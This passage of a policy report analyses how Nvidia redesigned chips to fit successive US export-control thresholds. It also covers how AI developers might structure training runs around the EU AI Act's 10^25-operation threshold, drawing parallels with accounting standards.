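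Imprecise standards depend heavily on courts and regulators. Nelson concluded that standards constrain aggressive reporting best when they are too imprecise to offer a safe harbour and vigorous enforcement penalises aggressive readings. A finance chief who expects no penalty can use the vagueness to report aggressively. Enforcement also has to allow for honest disagreement, so the SEC staff thought regulators should ask whether a judgement was reasonable on the facts available when the company made it.

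Consistent precedents can also give auditors a basis for insisting on a treatment without a percentage test. Salterio and Koonce (1997) gave audit managers and partners a disputed accounting treatment and a set of earlier cases. When the precedents all supported the same treatment, the auditors tended to insist on it, but when the precedents conflicted, they tended to accept the client's choice. Nelson therefore recommended that standard-setters rely more on examples and less on bright lines.

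In *Accounting standards, implementation guidance, and example-based reasoning*, Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007) drew on psychological research to predict that accountants will tend to see their own case as similar to whichever example the standard provides. A standard-setter who illustrates only the permitted treatment could therefore encourage companies to claim that treatment too often.

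## US limits on chip exports and the chips designed to fit them

Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, has designed at least five products to fit under US export limits. It was open about the redesigns, and the chips' specifications show which features it reduced for China and which it left unchanged. By contrast, researchers could only estimate how many American companies had structured their leases.

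The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, sets the limits. A company needs a licence to send China a chip that exceeds them, and BIS's default has usually been to refuse.

### The October 2022 rule

BIS issued its first limits for AI chips on 7 October 2022, because it thought China was using such chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it met both of these tests:

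1. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, was 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections except those to working memory.

The first test multiplies by bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS included the second test because training a large model takes many chips, which must constantly exchange results.

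Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scored 4,992. Its NVLink connection to other Nvidia chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS evidently set the thresholds with this chip in mind. The newer H100 scored 15,824 and had a 900 GB/s link.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 and H100 but a 400 GB/s link. Including the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer, the totals were 464 GB/s for the A800 and 528 GB/s for the H800. The H800 had more than three times the processing power set by the first limit, but it needed no licence because it was below the second. A chipmaker had to get below only one of BIS's two limits and could choose the one that cost it less, whereas a lessee under the 1976 lease standard had to avoid meeting any of the four tests.

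BIS wrote the transfer test to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so slowing a chip with a software setting that the customer could reverse would not have exempted it. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The company confirmed the chip's existence a month after the rule came out. It had a head start because the government had told it in August that the A100 and H100 would need licences.

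The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which is the best evidence of how much the slower link mattered. Its engineers arranged the work to limit traffic between chips and overlapped the remaining traffic with computation. The slower link therefore required extra engineering, but the H800 was still a very good training chip. BIS had restricted the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, but a new limit only stops future sales, so the chips already sold stay in use.

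### The October 2023 rule

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the transfer test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS wanted to catch chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either of two limits (BIS, 2023).

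The first measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidier version of the 2022 score:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.

The TPP formula multiplies by two because each step contains two operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that uses the same unit, calculates the H100's TPP as 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, since the chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion steps.

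The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres.

Only silicon made with a relatively modern type of transistor counts towards the area. BIS added the density measure to prevent workarounds such as combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Suppose a designer divided an H100, which has an area of 814 square millimetres, into four chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the old limit of 4,800, but it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would remain 19.4.

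For chips designed or marketed for data centres, BIS set two levels of control:

- The stricter level applied to a TPP of 4,800 or more, or to a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The milder level applied to a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or to a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send these chips to China after notifying BIS, unless BIS then demanded a licence.

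Nvidia's main reply was the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and reportedly uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the processing units disabled:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9.

The TPP is 1.3 per cent below 2,400, and the density is below 3.2, so the H20 escaped both levels of control.

The density limit made the redesign more expensive. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 has to be larger than 740 square millimetres to get below the limit of 3.2, so Nvidia had to use about as much silicon as in an H100 to sell a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance.

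Nvidia also made a new gaming card for China. BIS did not apply the density limits to chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Those with a higher TPP fell under the notification procedure, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, had a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D, which had the same clock speed but 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384, reducing the TPP to about 4,707.

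The RTX 4090D's density is about 7.7, so the stricter controls would have applied if Nvidia had marketed the same chip for data centres. However, a buyer can install gaming cards in a server.

### What the 2023 limits did not measure

A comparison of three Nvidia data-centre chips shows what the company could improve once BIS had stopped measuring transfer rates.

| Property | H100 | H800 | H20 |
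| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Link to other chips | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

In the H20, Nvidia restored the fast link it had removed from the H800. The H20 also had more memory than the H100 and higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from that memory. BIS had set no limit on memory size or bandwidth.

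Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering users. To produce each token of text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. For a single user,

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model.

The H20 can produce at most 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens a second, and the H100 at most 3,350 / 70 = 48. The H20, which Nvidia had reduced for export, is therefore 19 per cent faster on this task.

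When a chip serves many users at once, it can use the parameters for all of them each time it reads them from memory, so processing speed limits its output and the H100 is much faster. At about two operations per parameter, each token takes 140 billion operations, so the H20 can produce at most about 2,100 tokens a second across all users and the H100 about 14,100. (Both calculations ignore the memory that each user's conversation takes up.) The H20 was poor for large training runs but competitive for some kinds of use. Its uses have grown since 2023 because developers now let models do much more computing when they answer.

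Chip design has also made memory bandwidth scarce relative to processing speed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit processing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A limit on processing speed alone therefore left out memory, which was improving more slowly.

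### The 2025 licence requirement

In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. BIS did not publish the new limits in the Federal Register.

Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips it had already made and parts it had committed to buy. Three months later, the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

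By then Nvidia had another reduced chip ready, the RTX 6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB/s, just under the April limit of 1,400 GB/s. The limit was not public. The chip sold poorly, and in September China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying it.

The table shows the number of months from each rule to the first public announcement or report of the chip. Volume sales of the H20 began later, in 2024.

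| Rule | Measured quantity | Limit | Chip | Chip's value | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Transfer rate, all connections | 600 GB/s | A800 | 464 GB/s | 1 |
| October 2022 | Transfer rate, all connections | 600 GB/s | H800 | 528 GB/s | 5 |
| October 2023, data-centre chips | TPP | 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 | 1 |
| October 2023, data-centre chips | Performance density | 3.2 | H20 | 2.9 | 1 |
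| October 2023, other chips | TPP | 4,800 | RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 2 |
| April 2025, by letter | Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | RTX 6000D | 1,398 GB/s | 1 |

Nvidia took between one and five months to respond, while BIS took 12 months to restrict the A800 and H800 and 18 months to restrict the H20. Sunder described the same pattern in accounting, though a chipmaker can move this fast only by disabling parts of an existing design, because a new design takes years.

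The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to save time by putting rules into force before considering public comments. Companies asked for longer notice, but BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The history of leasing supports this argument, since American lessees used their two-year transition after 1976 to rewrite contracts.

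### Compliance or evasion

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 against redesigning a chip around a particular limit so that China could still use it for AI. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia said that it followed the rules and that the A800 met the government's "clear test".

Nvidia was right about the law. BIS had consulted industry experts extensively on the 2023 limits, and it chose numerical thresholds, which let a company work out what it may sell. The government also waited 16 months after Raimondo's warning before restricting the H20, so Nvidia could reasonably think that officials would tolerate the chip.

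Raimondo complained that the numbers were only a proxy for what China could do with the chips. The H800 is strong evidence for that view, because it could train a leading model, which BIS had set out to make harder. The case against the H20 is weaker, because BIS designed the 2023 limits mainly with training in mind, and the H20 was much worse at training.

Warnings like Raimondo's can still discourage structuring. A chipmaker that expects the next rule to cover its product has to allow for the risk of holding stock it can't sell, much as it would for a penalty. The $4.5 billion write-off shows that this risk can be large, but it did not stop Nvidia from then designing the RTX 6000D.

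### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have a TPP of 15,824, nearly seven times the H20's. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

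The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. This time BIS fitted the limits to existing chips. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918.

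Several conditions make it harder to design a chip for these limits:

- According to the rule's summary, the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The amended regulations do not repeat this condition.
- The processing performance exported to China and Macau in a given product may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers in the same product. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.
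- The exporter has to explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. Under the 2022 rule, BIS had relied on the highest figures in the maker's own manual or brochure.

Keeping a chip below the limits also benefits a chipmaker less than before. In 2023 the H20 needed no export licence, whereas BIS now reviews licence applications for the H200 case by case and can refuse them. Chipmakers therefore have less reason to redesign chips to fit the limits.

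The new limits were also far looser, so Nvidia had less need for a reduced chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the performance gap between the best restricted chip and the best available one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The rule therefore can't show how well the conditions would work under strict limits.

### Sales in 2026

Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own restrictions were one obstacle. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China let in limited deliveries for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips that the United States had licensed for them had to stay outside the mainland.

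Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family to China in its third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, discussed the decision with investors on 17 November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries, and quotes a Georgetown researcher who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. In early December 2026 the January rule was still in place, but Nvidia was not using it.

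### Smuggling and renting

Nvidia's redesigned chips were all lawful to export when it launched them, whereas smugglers move restricted chips to China without a licence and hide what they are doing. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, in which it said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Better-chosen limits would not have helped, because the chips were plainly above the existing ones and customs officers and investigators still had to find them.

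Renting is harder to classify. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip can rent time on one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. The chips never entered China, but the customers still got much of what the export limits were meant to deny them.

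The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with another threshold in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule, in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

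According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. The law firm thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are open to dispute. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

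### Splitting orders

Companies can get around a limit on total purchases by dividing the total among several buyers, without changing the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but exempted small orders, up to a combined TPP of 26,900,000 per buyer per year in most countries, or about 1,700 H100s. A company that wanted 5,000 could have tried to order them through three separate buyers, each under the limit. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so we don't know how often companies would have split their orders.

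BIS has tried to deal with the same problem in the remote-access rule by applying the threshold to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose two data centres each provide Chinese customers with a TPP of 7,000,000. If they are linked, the total is 14,000,000 and the exporter needs a licence, but if they are separate, neither exceeds the threshold.

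Keeping data centres separate would greatly hinder a customer that wanted to train one large model, because the chips have to work together. It would be much less of a problem for a customer that only wanted to run finished models, since each data centre can serve its own users. Morrison Foerster is already advising operators to check whether BIS might count their sites together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

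## The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations

US export rules restrict which chips a developer can buy. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to the models that developers make with those chips, and its main threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. Nvidia could get under a chip limit only by selling a weaker chip. A developer near the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations can get under it by training its model less, but it also has some choice over how to estimate the total and which operations to count.

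### The presumption

The threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies such a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That would be hard to judge during training, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

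The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply these articles. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training operations before the main training run begins. To rebut the presumption, a provider should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and officials will also consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. A provider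 can't use its safeguards to avoid the classification. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal.

Like FASB's 10 per cent presumption about equity, this one works in only one direction. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed risky, but there is no presumption that a smaller one is safe. The Commission can designate a smaller model as risky using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its parameters, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The annex also has a fixed threshold. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

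Designation is a weak deterrent to structuring, because the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. A company that trims a model's training to 9.5 × 10^24 operations and is later designated has avoided the duties until then without being fined. But if a company crosses 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the day it crossed, and the Commission can fine it.

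Strictly speaking, the Act also covers a model below 10^25 operations that has high-impact capabilities, even if nobody has designated it. But the Commission has yet to specify other ways of measuring those capabilities. Until it does, only two events trigger notification under its guidelines: crossing 10^25 and substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

### What a provider avoids by staying below

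All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also document the model, although some open-source providers are exempt. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, according to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*:

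- Notify the Commission.
- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU.
- Track, document and report serious incidents.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

An open-source provider that crosses the threshold takes on more new duties than other providers do, because it also loses its exemption from the documentation duties. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

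A company that already sells a much larger model has the evaluators and procedures it needs, so one more model above the threshold adds little burden. The incentive to structure around it should be greatest for a company whose best model would be its first to cross. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and this incentive may help explain why.

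### A billion parameters or 10^23 operations

A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should generally qualify. The Commission turned this into a compute figure in its guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

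The Commission had suggested 10^22 in its consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after concluding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

Three language models, which the European Commission describes without naming, show why parameters are a poor measure.

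| Model | Parameters | Training compute | At least a billion parameters? | Above 10^23? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| H | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

A parameter count does not measure how much data a model was trained on. Model A has six times as many parameters as model C but took 42 per cent less compute, because its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for model C.

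A limit of a billion parameters is also easy to get around. A developer planning a model with 1.05 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens could instead train one with 0.95 billion parameters on 22.1 trillion tokens. Both take about 1.26 × 10^23 operations, and the two models would probably be almost equally capable. The change would avoid the parameter limit but not a limit of 10^23 operations.

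The Commission also treats 10^23 operations as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, with exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23. Developers therefore gain less by aiming just below 10^23 than just below 10^25.

### What counts towards the total

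For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this rule to several techniques, including synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) and distillation (training a model to imitate another, called the parent).

| Counts | Does not count |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests that only diagnose the model |
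| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose weights (learned parameters) go into the new one | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Experiments that improve only the staff's knowledge |

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Fine-tuning therefore adds to the total, as does building on the weights of an earlier model. *Beyond Training* lists four routes around compute thresholds, and this rule largely closes three of them, at least when one company does all the work. The fourth, letting the finished model compute for longer when it answers, remains open because it is not training.

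All operations count equally toward the threshold, unlike in BIS's chip score, whatever the length of the numbers involved. A developer therefore can't reduce its total by training with shorter numbers.

The treatment of synthetic data leaves more room. Take the earlier model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose that its developer first uses a model with 500 billion parameters to write 5 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token,

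generation = 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24.

The total is 1.13 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Discarding most of the text does not lower the total, because the discarded samples count too. But if the developer publishes the text, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls back to 6.3 × 10^24.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that made the data itself, but the guidelines make no exception for this case. Publishing the data would give the developer's competitors 5 trillion tokens of useful text, so few companies are likely to do it just to avoid the threshold.

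### The margin of error

Providers may estimate their compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a company reports 9.5 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.24 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. Only a report below about 7.7 × 10^24 would rule out a true total above it.

One of the two methods in the guidelines is the formula based on parameters and tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

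training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 114 days to reach 10^25 operations if each ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the developer assumed 45 per cent of peak speed instead of 50, its estimate for the same 114 days would be 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Lessees had similar freedom in choosing the discount rate under the 1976 standard.

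The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and monitor actual compute use as training proceeds. A company that knowingly reported a false figure would be in breach. But with a permitted error of 30 per cent, officials would struggle to prove that a report of 9 × 10^24 operations was dishonest when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

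If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for a company that modifies it is 1 × 10^25. A company whose modification takes 0.9 × 10^25 operations stays below that threshold and does not become a provider. But a company that used slightly more than 10^25 operations to train a new model from scratch would have to notify the Commission.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. It chose a third because it expects a modification that large to change the model significantly, with an effect on systemic risk that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications reached that size.

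If a modifier of a model with systemic risk can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original took, it must use a threshold of a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. The same modification of 0.9 × 10^25 operations would then make it a provider. The Commission's fallback gives modifiers a reason to find out the original's compute, whereas lessees under the 1976 lease standard benefited from not knowing the lessor's interest rate.

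The one-third rule also has gaps when several companies are involved. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the first company never crossed 10^25 and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Three unrelated companies could also each in turn add 0.9 × 10^25 to a model that began at 3 × 10^25 without any of them becoming a provider, because the guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications.

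Accounting has the same unit-of-account problem, although the Commission has ruled out the most obvious abuse here. Work that another company does on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor for the last part of training. The one-third figure is also only an indicator, and officials can depart from it.

### Has anyone structured around 10^25?

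No study appears to have tested for bunching just below 10^25 operations, and there is no well-documented case like Union Pacific's 89.9 per cent lease. This absence is weak evidence that structuring is rare, because the available data could hardly reveal structuring even if it were common.

Public counts of large models come mainly from the research group Epoch AI, and reports of them conflict. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025. In April 2026, the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions put the number of "notable" models above the threshold at 12. In May 2026, the same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number of models at more than 30. The three figures are almost certainly not all counts of the same thing, and none shows how many models fall just below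 the threshold.

Even with perfect data, a bunching test would have few models to work with. Kumar and Manning found that developers spend roughly ten times as much total compute on models that are ten times larger. This implies about as many models between 10^24 and 10^25 as between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose that 30 models a year fall between 10^24 and 10^25, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number expected between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 is then

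30 × log10(10/9) = 1.4.

Finding five there would be suspicious, since chance would produce five or more only about 1 per cent of the time. But outsiders have to estimate the compute of many models from incomplete information. If their estimates were off by up to 30 per cent in either direction, models designed to use 9.5 × 10^24 operations would appear on both sides of the threshold.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball raised a more basic difficulty, which is that compute is a cost, so developers already try to get the same results with less of it. A threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Among other examples, Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters. US law also regulates banks differently depending on their size, but banks generally want to grow, so one that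 stays small to avoid a rule gives up growth.

If Ball is right, altering the project can save a developer money and also avoid the EU's duties, as when better engineering reduces a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could tell from the result whether the developer wanted to save money or avoid the duties. Other developers stay below 10^25 because they can't get enough chips.

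Ball's argument is weaker for developers' best models. Developers have generally used savings from better methods to train more capable models, not to spend less. Kumar and Manning estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year. A company competing for the lead would lose a great deal by stopping at 10^25 operations, which by 2026 was far below the largest runs. Structuring is more plausible for mid-sized models, whose developers are also most likely to be saving money.

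The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to document their assumptions, so there should be a dated plan for each model that officials could compare with the finished run. The comparison might show that a company cut its compute late to stay below the threshold, but a well-advised company would avoid a late cut by planning for 9.5 × 10^24 operations from the start.

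### How the threshold drifts

Some critics call the 10^25 threshold outdated, which could mean that it is too low or too high. EU negotiators settled on the number in 2023. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, an estimate cited earlier, compute would in effect double four times in three years. Training a model with the abilities of a 10^25 model from late 2023 would then take about 6 × 10^23 operations in late 2026, so a regulator worried about those abilities should lower the threshold.

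The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. If the largest run quadrupled in size every year, it would reach 3.2 × 10^27 operations by 2026, 320 times the threshold. A regulator worried only about the most advanced models should therefore raise the threshold.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold as models improve, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The European Commission says that the required level is not fixed. This relative standard should also make the presumption easier to rebut for a model barely above 10^25 operations. But a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack is still dangerous when a better one exists, so there is a safety argument against raising the threshold just because the best models have improved.

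If the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, it will cover many more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded it by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26, the range is 45 to 148.

They began with the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They then assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023 and a range of assumptions about the largest run's share.

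The database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so the forecast could be too low. It could also be too high as an estimate of the EU's workload, since some models will never reach the EU market. The forecast also doesn't account for companies that shrink or withhold models because of the law. Because its range is so wide, finding fewer models above 10^25 than predicted would not be good evidence of structuring either.

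Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The workload would stay manageable, but developers would lose some certainty, because a competitor's larger run could raise the threshold while their own model was in training.

The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities, but gave low priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the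 Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, also left the threshold in place. It added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that it also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These delays did not affect the duties that apply above 10^25 operations, because high-risk systems are a separate category based on how people use AI.

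### Enforcement since August 2026

Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's preferred first step, before it uses its formal powers.

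The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If the unit stays that size and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be more than four models above the threshold per staff member by the end of 2028. The case for assessing large models individually, without a numerical filter, weakens as their number grows.

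The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a company that kept improving an old model could keep the later deadline, while a competitor that trained a new one would have to comply at once. This advantage lasts only until the 2027 deadline and shrinks as old models fall behind.

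### Models used only in-house

A company could also try to avoid the duties by not selling its largest model. The AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

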